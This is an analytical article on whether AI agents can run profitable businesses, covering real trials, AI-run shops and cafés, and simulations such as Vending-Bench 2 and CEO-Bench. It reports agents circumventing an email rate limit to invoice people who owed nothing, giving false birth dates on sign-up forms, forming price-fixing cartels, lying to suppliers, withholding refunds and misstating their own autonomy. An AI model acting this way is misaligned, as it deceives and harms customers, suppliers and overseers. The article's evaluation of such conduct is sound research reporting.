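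Rescheck Desk came closest to covering its cash costs. Two more sales at the same price, with no extra spending, would have put it about $24 ahead before computing costs. This gives some support to Andon Labs' conclusion, as Faisal relays it, that the best models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. However, the computing bill is missing, which weakens that conclusion. In the September trial, each agent used about $400 of computing in 72 hours. If the fifteen businesses each had a similar bill, their computing cost more than twice the $2,742 on the leaderboard. The models and harnesses were different, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

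### Successes that people report about themselves

Outside such trials, people publish their own accounts of money-making agents, and some claim a profit. One of these, *1 Human 4 AI Agents 4 Profitable Micro-Apps in 72 Hours*, comes from a site that advertises "real customers and real revenue." Its author describes his job as building, refereeing and putting the product online. By that description, a person settled disagreements between the agents and decided what to release, so the apps are evidence of what a programmer can do with four AI assistants. Any claim of profit also has to account for costs, including several days of the author's time and the tokens the four models used.

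Other accounts report failure. *Case File #0781* covers 781 cycles of work by a group of agents that built products, set prices and tried to sell, with no human involvement in daily decisions. The agents tried at least 13 ways of reaching customers and ended with no users and no revenue. In Vasquez MyGuy's *I'm Running 20 Businesses With AI*, the narrator introduces itself as an AI agent in a three-month contest against two others. In its first week it sent 53 cold emails, got no replies and sold nothing.

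Failures like these are a little more believable than successes, because fewer people would invent them. But a frank account of failure also attracts readers, and either author may have something to promote. Outsiders can't check who wrote the posts, how often a person stepped in, or how many similar projects people abandoned without writing about them. The explanations in the posts also need checking. *Case File #0781* attributes its lack of search traffic to Google Search Console, a tool for website owners, which it says requires a human to verify their identity. But Google lets owners prove control of a site by adding a file or a domain record, which an agent with access to the site could do. Opening the required Google account might be harder for an agent, because Google often asks for a phone number.

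Companies that sell agent software have an even clearer stake in whether agents can make money. The claims for Cofounder 3 feature seven companies, but that count doesn't show whether any of them made a profit. Judging that would require each company's sales and costs, the work that people did, and the number of other companies started with the same software that didn't make the list. Polsia's large number of customer businesses is similarly hard to interpret, since half of its customers leave in the first month.

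The two Bottleneck Labs trials are better evidence than any of these. The group published the full logs of the September run, so readers can check its account, and it reported an unflattering result. But it is a small organization describing its own experiments, and it picked the most dramatic episodes for its headlines. Andon Labs builds the platform its fifteen businesses ran on, so it has a commercial interest in agents that can run companies. Its finding that all fifteen businesses lost money goes against that interest.

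### Why so few people bought anything

The trials are easier to compare side by side.

| | July trial | September trial | Make Me a Million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventures | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Starting point | A live app | No business | No business |
| Money for each | $350 | $300 | $1,000 |
| Hours | 24 | 72 | 77 |
| Unsolicited email | Yes, to testers | Yes, to strangers | Forbidden |
| Revenue | $0 | $0 | $825.91 |
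| Fall in cash | $99.50 | $359.80 | $2,742 |
| Computing | About $347 (inferred) | About $2,800 | Unpublished |

The agents' main difficulty was finding customers, not making something to sell. They built websites, audited code and wrote reports for builders, and a few people paid for the results. But the September trial had only 11 visitors. Faisal gives about 4% as a typical share of ad clicks that turn into purchases for businesses run by people. At that rate, there would be a 64% chance that none of the 11 visitors bought anything, so we can learn very little from the trial about whether the products were any good.

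Many people who start businesses alone also fail to find customers. The software architect in Chengdu who built two products that nobody used had the same AI tools and a human identity, and he worked on them for far longer than 72 hours. An agent's failure to find customers in three days therefore does not prove that AI has a special defect, but it does mean that agents have not yet solved this problem.

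Sign-up checks explain some of the shortage. They kept Saul off Reddit, Product Hunt and the patients' forum, and in the Make Me a Million test Fable and Astra balked at forms that Neon completed with false answers. Passing these checks has little to do with business skill, and a person with a phone and a birth date could clear many of them in minutes. But access alone was not enough in the September trial, where the agents started with working bank, email and payment accounts and tools for getting past bot checks, and still sold nothing.

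Advertising made the clearest difference. All 12 sales in the Make Me a Million test came through Google Ads, while the seven agents in September barely advertised. Fable was the only model to sell steadily, but just 1.7% of the clicks on its ads led to a purchase, which implies about 650 clicks for its 11 sales. If 4% had led to a purchase, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales, worth around $1,640 at Fable's average price. Its five businesses would then have lost about $70 in total instead of $1,013, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fulfill.

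Luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since a seller who expects 26 sales will get 11 or fewer well under 1% of the time. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable, because typical businesses have had time to improve their ads and collect reviews, while Fable's websites had existed for a day or two. Its choice of products also matters. Santa Picked Up was spending at least four times as much as it took in, so it would have lost money on each sale even at 4%.

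Idling made the lack of customers worse. A business with almost no visitors and most of its money unspent has no good reason to wait. Some waiting is reasonable once an agent has sent emails or placed ads, because it can do little until people respond, and a website can take orders while the agent sleeps. Saul read about 13 million tokens an hour in July, while the seven agents averaged roughly half a million an hour each in September. The real difference in activity is probably smaller, because the September bill works out at around $10 per million tokens, ten times the July rate, which suggests that repeated text was counted differently in the two totals.

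The agents also had no reason to hurry or save tokens, because they weren't charged for computing. But the models' habits in long runs may matter more here than any weighing of incentives. They learned mostly from tasks with a clear end, and "make money" has none. After its first idea failed, an agent could try another, improve the old one or wait, and only waiting carried no risk of visible failure.

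### What came from the clock, the rules and the prompts

Few human businesses would make a profit in their first three days. A new website takes weeks or longer to rank well in search results, and a new company has no reputation or repeat customers. The September trial and the Make Me a Million test also counted the full cost of starting up against about three days of sales. A longer run would have eased these problems, but not for a business that spent $420 to make a $169 sale, because it would lose more the longer it traded unless the agent learned to spend less on each sale. None of the trials lasted long enough to show whether agents learn this, so fifteen losses out of fifteen in one short test don't prove that a longer test would end the same way.

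The season and the rules also shaped the Make Me a Million results. Several of the fifteen businesses sold Christmas products, which suited early December but would not have sold in February. The 24-hour delivery rule excluded most goods that need shipping and any service that takes a person several days. The ban on contacting strangers prevented spam and left paid ads as the obvious way to find customers. This was the only trial that banned cold email and the only one with any real sales. Andon Labs' agents also ran on newer models and had more money, so the ban can't explain all of the difference. But the 2,797 emails sent in the September trial brought no real sales, so there is little evidence that the ban hurt the later agents.

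The prompts may explain a good part of the dishonesty. In July the agent faced a deadline and a threat that its operator would close the business. An unsigned summary, *GPT 5.6 Sol Fails to Autonomously Run a Business in 24-Hour Experiment*, describes the agent's prompt as heavily favoring short-term growth and spending. Under those conditions, money left over at the end is worthless, and so is customer goodwill, which matters only if the business continues. Buying testers and giving the app away are quite good ways to have more users by the deadline, even though they are bad ways to build a company.

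GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both Bottleneck Labs trials, which allows a rough comparison. In September, it had three times as long as in July and a prompt that simply asked for money. It sent 20 messages and tried to buy exposure, which was milder than its conduct in July. There was only one run under each prompt, so the difference could be due to chance, or to selling a service instead of an app that was already struggling.

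Pressure from the prompt can't explain everything. Seven agents worked under the same September instructions, but only Qwen and Grok sent invoices to people who owed them nothing. Both did so just after an email provider limited their messages. They treated the limit as a technical fault to get around, although it was meant to protect people from what they were doing. In the Make Me a Million test, a rule prohibited that tactic and Andon Labs required easy refunds, yet Neon still gave false birth dates and promised customers things it did not yet have.

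## Can an agent run a real shop or café at a profit?

The agents in the Make Me a Million test had to think up a business and find buyers within about three days. An agent that takes over a shop has an easier start, because people have already chosen the premises and customers walk past the door. Since early 2025, agents have managed vending machines in offices, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The vending machines eventually began to sell goods above cost. As of the latest reports, the shop and the café had yet to make a profit.

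### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Early in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock and what to charge. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, it could search the web, use email, keep notes, change checkout prices, and use Slack, where customers messaged it with requests. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window.

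Andon Labs' staff did the physical work, restocking the fridge for an hourly fee. The company also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose emails never reached the outside world. The trial therefore tested how well Claudius chose and priced goods much more than how it would cope with late deliveries.

Claudius lost money mostly by selling too cheaply. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy ornament, and others then asked for them too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and a large purchase of them caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Claudius also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online. It replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the drink was free, and kept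 doing so after a customer pointed this out.

Employees soon found that they could get discounts by asking. When one questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. A chatbot can usually serve its operator by pleasing users, but a shopkeeper often has to refuse customers' requests.

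### Seven machines and a one-dollar truck

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Its *Safety Report* (2025) puts their total sales at just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in.

The worst case began when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. It agreed to sell one customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. When someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent worked out that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and canceled the orders.

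Almost none of that loss was real, because a person had to approve every purchase. The same rule protected Andon Labs when an impostor copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Human review also stopped an email in which an agent tried to license algorithms from MIT for a customer who claimed to have a million dollars. The agents running these machines had human reviewers, and an agent with a payment card and no reviewer could have done far worse.

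### Phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports on a second phase in which the office shop did much better. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also create payment links to collect money before ordering anything. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

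Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, and giveaways halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks it had many of the same blind spots. In one message it set a quarterly target of $15,000, reported sales of $2,649.20 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. At night the two agents sometimes drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence."

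Fixed procedures helped more. Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting for a new product. The prices and delivery times it quoted then went up and became more realistic. A separate agent for custom merchandise also did well, and found a way to make money on some tungsten cubes after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine.

Anthropic's chart of profits shows that weeks with a negative margin had largely disappeared, but the company also jokes that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. Its report doesn't give the cost of tokens, floor space in its own offices or the etching machine. It also leaves out the cost of the time staff spent stocking the shelves, including two people in New York and London, and getting the agents out of trouble. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions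 for January, both agents were ready to sign until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Profit on these terms means that the agents had learned to sell snacks for more than they paid, which was progress after phase one. We can't tell from this whether the margin would have covered one afternoon of an engineer's help each week.

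### A newsroom empties the machine

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees were tiring of tricking Claudius, so the company put a vending machine in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom and let reporters test the set-ups from both phases. The reporters talked the agent into giving away all its stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to accounts linked by Slashdot. It lost hundreds of dollars. Saporiti calls it the "socialist" vending machine in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence*.

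The reporters were trying to break the machine, so their success is a poor guide to how much money a shop would lose to ordinary customers. Still, a shop open to the public can't choose its customers, and a trick that works once can spread quickly. Nobody can talk an ordinary vending machine into a discount, because it can't change its prices. Claudius needed that power to run a business, but it couldn't reliably tell a good reason for a discount from a bad one.

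### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved from office fridges to a shop in Cow Hollow, a San Francisco neighborhood with plenty of foot traffic. The rent is $7,500 a month. Its agent, Luna, runs on Claude. After the founders signed the lease, Luna found painters and contractors, advertised for staff and interviewed the candidates, according to The Star. It hired two full-time workers. KTVU reported soon after the opening that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely.

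The founders were right. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It muddled the work schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. When *IEEE Spectrum* visited, two customers had come in during the first hour of a clerk's shift, and both took free pins and stickers but bought nothing. According to the SFGate report that Slashdot quotes, $40,000 of Luna's $100,000 was gone by September, and revenue was far below the cost of the tokens.

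Even the remaining $60,000 probably overstates how well the shop is doing. Five months of rent come to $37,500, and wages for the two workers would add about $35,000 if each cost $20 an hour. Together these would exceed $72,000 before stock, building work or tokens, yet the balance fell by only $40,000. With so few buyers, sales can hardly have covered the difference. Andon Labs is therefore probably paying some large bills separately, most likely the wages, since it formally employs the staff.

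Accounts also differ on how much Luna decides by itself. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's voice, describes dozens of decisions a day about prices, orders, schedules and publicity, most of them made without human input. Luna takes broken tools and strategic questions to "the Board," meaning people at Andon Labs. SFGate's reporter, however, concluded that people still have to rubber-stamp any decision Luna makes. People did review the dismissal of the employee who kept arriving late.

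Luna's claims about its own independence are weak evidence without logs to check them against. Its claim in a Sherwood News interview that it owns Andon Market is false. When asked who kept prices fair, one of Andon Labs' vending agents made up a four-person pricing team, including their names.

### Andon Café

The café in Stockholm opened on April 18, 2026, managed by an AI agent called Mona. According to Landymore, the agent set up the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries. It also advertised for a barista on LinkedIn. About 30 people applied, some with doctorates, and it hired a man who had made coffee for four years. A woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby handles the register and the technical side but rarely visits.

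The café took in 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks, according to COINTURK FINANCE's *AI-Run Café Faces Mixed Outcomes in Stockholm*. PYMNTS wrote that business had "boomed" in this period. If ingredients cost 30% of sales and one barista worked ten hours a day at 200 kronor an hour, including payroll taxes, ingredients and wages would have taken 41,200 kronor. The remaining 2,800 kronor, about $260, would have had to pay for two weeks of rent, electricity and tokens in central Stockholm. On those assumptions, the café was losing money despite its strong sales.

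In June, Nextgov/FCW reported that a screen on the café's wall showed a balance of 18,486 kronor (about $1,700), down from a starting stake of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000). The café had lost another 715 kronor that morning. If it had lost that much every day, it would have run out of money within a month. It was still trading in November, so Andon Labs has presumably added more money.

Customers have also become scarce. In May, Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reported 50 to 80 visitors a day. By November, Tuutti reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. Not every visitor buys something, and a café with outdoor tables does better in summer than in November, but the weather alone probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

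| | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|
| Money at the start | $100,000 | 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) |
| Latest reported balance | $60,000 in September | 18,486 kronor (about $1,700) in June |
| Latest sign of trade | Two visitors in an hour, no sale | Fewer than ten purchases on most days |
| Token cost | Far above revenue | Equal to or above revenue on many days |

Besides the shop and the café, Andon Labs has agents running four radio stations. A station needs no shelves or sales clerks, so it avoids much of the cost of the other two. It still has to earn money through advertising or donations, so a popular station could lose money just as a busy café can.

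### Why the agents made these mistakes

Eagerness to please did the most damage in the offices, where customers could bargain with the agent all day. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped counter this, whether the reminder came from staff or from a well-meaning customer. Newer models and stricter prompts reduced the problem when customers were honest, but the reporters showed that they did not eliminate it. The problem is smaller in the shop and the café, perhaps because strangers buying a coffee rarely ask for concessions such as refunds.

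Memory loss has been harder to fix. Mona booked an event for 150 people and forgot to tell the staff. Luna repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in photographs of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to pick it up. Better record-keeping can fix some of these problems, as it did when Claudius could see what it had paid for each item. But the harness can only retrieve what someone has told it to save, and few designers would anticipate the need for a note about an electrical cover.

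Both agents also have a poor understanding of what people nearby want and what the premises allow. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It then bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that call for fresh ones. In San Francisco, SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) describes $28 mugs and a telephone checkout where customers had to pick up a handset and ask Luna what anything cost. A manager who could see customers put a mug down and leave might have labelled the prices.

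The agents also need something to prompt them. Business Today (2026) reports that Mona wakes about every half hour, reads its messages, makes its decisions and goes dormant again. A human manager can see that a room is empty, but Mona finds out only if a sensor, a sales report or a barista puts it in the text Mona reads. Claudius could research prices in phase one, but did so reliably only once its instructions required it.

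Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the tools and prompts at the same time as the models, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from better models. The café offers a rough test, because Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 there to compare how each ran it. The barista told Nextgov/FCW that Mona used to be relaxed but now checks stock down to the box and asks why a table didn't order cinnamon buns. Yet on the day of Nextgov/FCW's visit, Mona, now running on GPT-5.5, had not ordered any cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable. It had also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the café was locked and the driver had no key.

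### Is it the rent?

Andon Labs attributes the losses at the shop and the café to high rents and the cost of staff, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). The company says that the best models could run vending machines at a profit by the end of 2025, and that the shop and the café get noticeably better with each new model. It expects both to become profitable.

This argument has some merit. A vending machine in a client's office needs no sales clerk and probably pays no rent, while the shop has to cover about $14,500 a month in wages and rent, on the wage assumed earlier. If half the price of each item is gross profit, the shop needs $29,000 of sales a month to break even before paying for tokens. That is nearly $1,000 a day, or about 35 of the $28 mugs. Many human shopkeepers would fail to sell that much too. There is also some evidence that Luna manages staff well enough.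 One clerk called Luna a "decent manager" who is flexible about time off, and Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports satisfied employees alongside the losses.

The shop would lose money even if it paid no rent or wages, because its revenue doesn't cover the cost of its tokens. On many days the same is true of the café.

Small scale is a better excuse, because much of the token bill stays the same however many people come in. Suppose Mona's tokens cost 600 kronor a day (an invented figure). With ten purchases a day, they would add 60 kronor to each, but with 80 they would add only 7.50 kronor. A busier café could easily cover that. But bringing in customers is a large part of a manager's job, and Luna has had five months and a good location to do it.

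### Is it the novelty?

A less flattering possibility is that many of the customers come to see the AI. SFist expected the shop's most likely buyers to be tourists who film themselves talking to Luna and perhaps buy a mug with its logo. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a man who went there to test the system by haggling, as well as people who wandered in without knowing about the AI. The café presents itself to customers as the first run by an AI and has a telephone on the wall for talking to Mona. When asked about its hopes for the café, Mona mentioned people coming for the novelty.

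If that reading is right, the agents would earn less in an ordinary shop than their early sales suggest, and sales should fall as curiosity fades. The café's decline between May and November fits this prediction. But often running out of buns could also explain the decline, since curious visitors who can't get lunch are unlikely to become regulars. Fame also adds expenses, because it attracts people who call the manager without buying anything, and those calls use tokens.

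The two readings can both be true. Rent and wages are hard to cover, and curiosity helped the agents for a while but not enough to make a profit. There is no comparable business with a human manager, the same rent and the same press coverage for either one, so nobody can say how much of the loss is due to the agent. The low sales also reflect the aims of people at the shop. Its store lead told Axios in April that "we're not pushing sales," although Luna's instructions were to make a profit.

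Andon Labs may profit from the shop even if the shop itself never makes money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except as a marketing tool for the company, and concedes that articles like his own help. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Andon Labs' main business is testing models for AI companies before release, partly with its Vending-Bench simulation. For such a firm, a shop that loses $40,000 and appears in newspapers around the world could be cheap advertising. Any profit from that advertising would come from Andon Labs' clients, and would be due to the publicity Luna attracted rather than to how well it ran the shop.

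In September, Andon Labs began offering Pion, the platform behind its shops, to outside businesses through a waiting list. An established bakery with regular customers and no press attention would be a fairer test than either of the company's own premises. Its owner could also compare the agent's results with what the bakery earned under a human manager.

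## What do simulated businesses show about earning ability?

A simulation can help show how much of a shop's loss is the agent's fault, because it can easily run the same shop many times under different managers, with the same rent, weather and passers-by. This is impossible with a real shop. The best agents now multiply their starting money in some simulated businesses, while closely related models lose money in real ones.

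### A year with a simulated vending machine

Andon Labs built its first simulation early in 2025. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model failed in some. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to when the context window filled up, so a lack of memory probably wasn't the main cause.

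The current version, Vending-Bench 2, gives the agent $500, an email address and an outdoor vending machine in San Francisco. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them to ask for prices. A language model plays the suppliers, some of whom quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch. The agent haggles, pays, waits for the goods to reach a storage room, moves them into the machine and sets the prices. The simulator calculates sales from the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Deliveries sometimes run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds.

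The machine's location costs $2 a day, so an agent that sells nothing runs out of money after 250 days. The run ends early if the agent misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Otherwise, the score is the bank balance after a year, not including the value of unsold stock.

These were the leading scores in late September 2026, averaged over five or six runs. The last column compares them with $63,000, Andon Labs' own estimate of what a good strategy would earn.

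| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

A difference of one place in the table means little. Andon Labs gives Astra's average a margin of error of about $1,070 either way, nearly as much as the gap between Astra and GPT-6 Sol.

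The long-run trend is clearer. The record was $5,478 until February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 raised it to $8,018, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). By September the record was nearly twice that. Andon Labs' straight-line fit to the successive records rises by $822 a month. Scores from the first version don't belong on that line because Andon Labs changed both the rules and the scoring.

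Epoch AI describes the $63,000 as what a strong human strategy could reach, but the figure was calculated rather than taken from a human player's result. Andon Labs assumed that a good strategy would make $206 a day for 302 days. If the record keeps rising by $822 a month, it will take nearly five more years to reach $63,000.

### What a simulated year costs

The score leaves out the cost of running the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that cost as $810 a run for GPT-6 Astra, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. After subtracting it and the $500 of seed capital, Astra would have $14,205 left and GPT-6 Sol $13,824, so Astra's lead shrinks from $1,087 to $381. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent's instructions mention a charge of $100 per million output tokens. This suggests that some token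 cost is already deducted from the simulated account. If so, subtracting the real cost counts tokens twice, and the true remainders are a little higher.

Either way, tokens cost a small share of the simulated profit, whereas Mona's tokens often cost as much as the café takes in, or more. This is partly because each simulated day takes few messages, about 8 to 16, for a total of 3,000 to 6,000 in a whole run. Mona wakes about 48 times a day whether or not anything has happened, so it reaches 6,000 wake-ups in about four months.

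### Five hundred days of a start-up

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave sixteen models a harder job than running a vending machine, which involves few kinds of decision. Each had to run NovaMind, an invented software company, for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent writes Python programs that call 34 tools, for example to set prices, buy advertising, fund research or negotiate with large clients. It can also search a database of orders, cancellations and payments. The score is the cash left on the last day, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero.

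The simulator contains 26 groups of customers. Each customer has a hidden budget and minimum quality, and subscribes only if the product is good enough for the price. The agent has to infer these preferences from sales, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network. A competitor keeps raising customers' expectations. Research costs money immediately, and any return comes weeks later.

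Each model had three attempts.

| | Cash after its best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | Bankrupt on day 59 | 3 of 3 |

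Only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 finished with more money than they started with, and these results are from their best runs. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs. Across all sixteen models, 25 of 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. An owner who hired one of these agents would get a single run and couldn't choose the best of three.

Fable 5 kept revising its plan until the end. It spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, while Grok 4.20 spent 11%. The competitor was slower to copy these improvements. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also predicted their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than the weakest models did, and made better choices about where to advertise.

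The other models failed in different ways. Grok 4.20 lasted 36 days on average. GPT-5.5 built up $6.6 million partway through its best run but finished with $33,000. Opus 4.7 cut spending early and then waited, which kept its business running but earned nothing.

High final cash did not always mean a healthy company. GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base dwindle to nothing by day 420, and Opus 4.8 lost all its customers about halfway through, so both companies ended with cash but no ongoing business. If only the cash on day 500 counts, it can make sense to stop investing in customers well before then.

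No model beat the program with fixed rules, which contains no language model. It follows simple rules, keeping prices constant, concentrating on a few customer groups and adjusting its server capacity to recent use. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings for the program and reported the best one, while the agents had to learn the market as they went. The researchers also estimate very loosely that a perfect player could finish with $2.2 billion, so both the program and the agents left almost all of the available money unearned.

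### What agents do when only the balance counts

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores each separately. In a July 2026 round, every agent was paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200, TechFeed reports.

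TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games. It recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors.

Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, reasoned similarly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered presenting the practice as "market stabilization." In a separate set of simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It also reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway," so it's hard to know how it would act with real customers. It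 might behave better, but it might also mistake a real shop for a test.

Lies to suppliers were subtler. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and been refused. The competing supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, so forgetting doesn't count as lying. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers by that standard. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and Grok recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

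These tactics work partly because the simulated world hardly punishes them. Opus 4.6 finished with a balance of about $8,000 and, according to Claude World, noted that avoiding refunds had saved it "hundreds of dollars." In the real world, forming a cartel could lead to prosecution. A customer denied a refund could ask the bank to reverse the card payment, and a payment processor may close the account of a seller with too many such disputes.

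The false quotes may be worth more than the refunds. If Opus 5.5 sold 20 sodas a day (an invented figure), saving 35 cents on each would come to about $2,550 a year, more than a quarter of its average balance. Some of that gain might be possible outside the simulation, since human buyers also bluff about rival offers, but a real wholesaler won't sell below cost. Chen and colleagues criticize Vending-Bench because a supplier played by a language model can reward promises that no real business would believe. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated year of online retail, avoids this problem by fixing each supplier's economics in advance, so that a language model only words the replies.

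Misconduct isn't necessary for a high score, however. Andon Labs says that GPT-6 Astra, which leads the table, never lied. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer with a faulty item and still finished ahead of Opus 4.7 in the Arena, which refunded none. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) does describe a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Opus 5.5, which gave up collusion, also scored below Opus 5, but it did so when running alone, with no rivals to collude with, so the drop must have another cause. One could measure what misconduct is worth by running the same model in the current simulator and in a version where cheated customers and suppliers retaliate.

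### Why simulated profits turn into real losses

Free computing is the easiest explanation to rule out. All the businesses in the Make Me a Million test lost money even before token costs were counted. And if Vending-Bench 2 subtracted the cost of running the model, Astra's profit would fall by only about 5%.

Sign-up checks are a more likely explanation for the gap between simulated and real results, since a simulated agent starts with working accounts and never has to give a date of birth. But removing the checks wouldn't be enough, because the agents in Bottleneck Labs' September trial had working accounts and still sold nothing.

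Time explains more, because a Vending-Bench agent would probably also show a loss after 77 hours, since it has to pay for stock before it can sell any. When Chen and colleagues shortened their simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximize cash by then, every model they tested finished below its starting balance. A loss after three days is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do over a year. But the San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café have run for months, so time can't be the whole explanation.

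The largest difference between Vending-Bench 2 and the real trials is probably demand. The simulator supplies the customers, and a cold drink at a sensible price sells without any marketing, whereas finding buyers was the hardest part of the real trials. CEO-Bench partly tests the effect of this difference, because its simulated start-up, NovaMind, begins with no customers and has to attract them. Opus 4.7 ranks near the top in Vending-Bench 2, but its best run in CEO-Bench lost 93% of its money. Fable 5 scored well below Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench 2 but came first in CEO-Bench. The shortage of customers can't fully explain these results, though, because NovaMind also faces a strong competitor and slow payoffs, and removing the competitor made the simulation much easier.

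The office vending machines, which eventually sold goods above cost, support the same conclusion because their location brings in customers, much as the simulator does.

The evidence can't distinguish a lack of demand from a lack of reputation, because a website will have no sales whether nobody wants to use it or nobody trusts it yet. To tell the two apart, researchers could have an agent sell the same product under a new name and under the name of an established shop.

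Competition also reduces earnings. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone but $10,530, or 27% less, in the Arena with two rivals at the same location. A new business advertising online faces stronger competition, from every established seller who wants the same customer.

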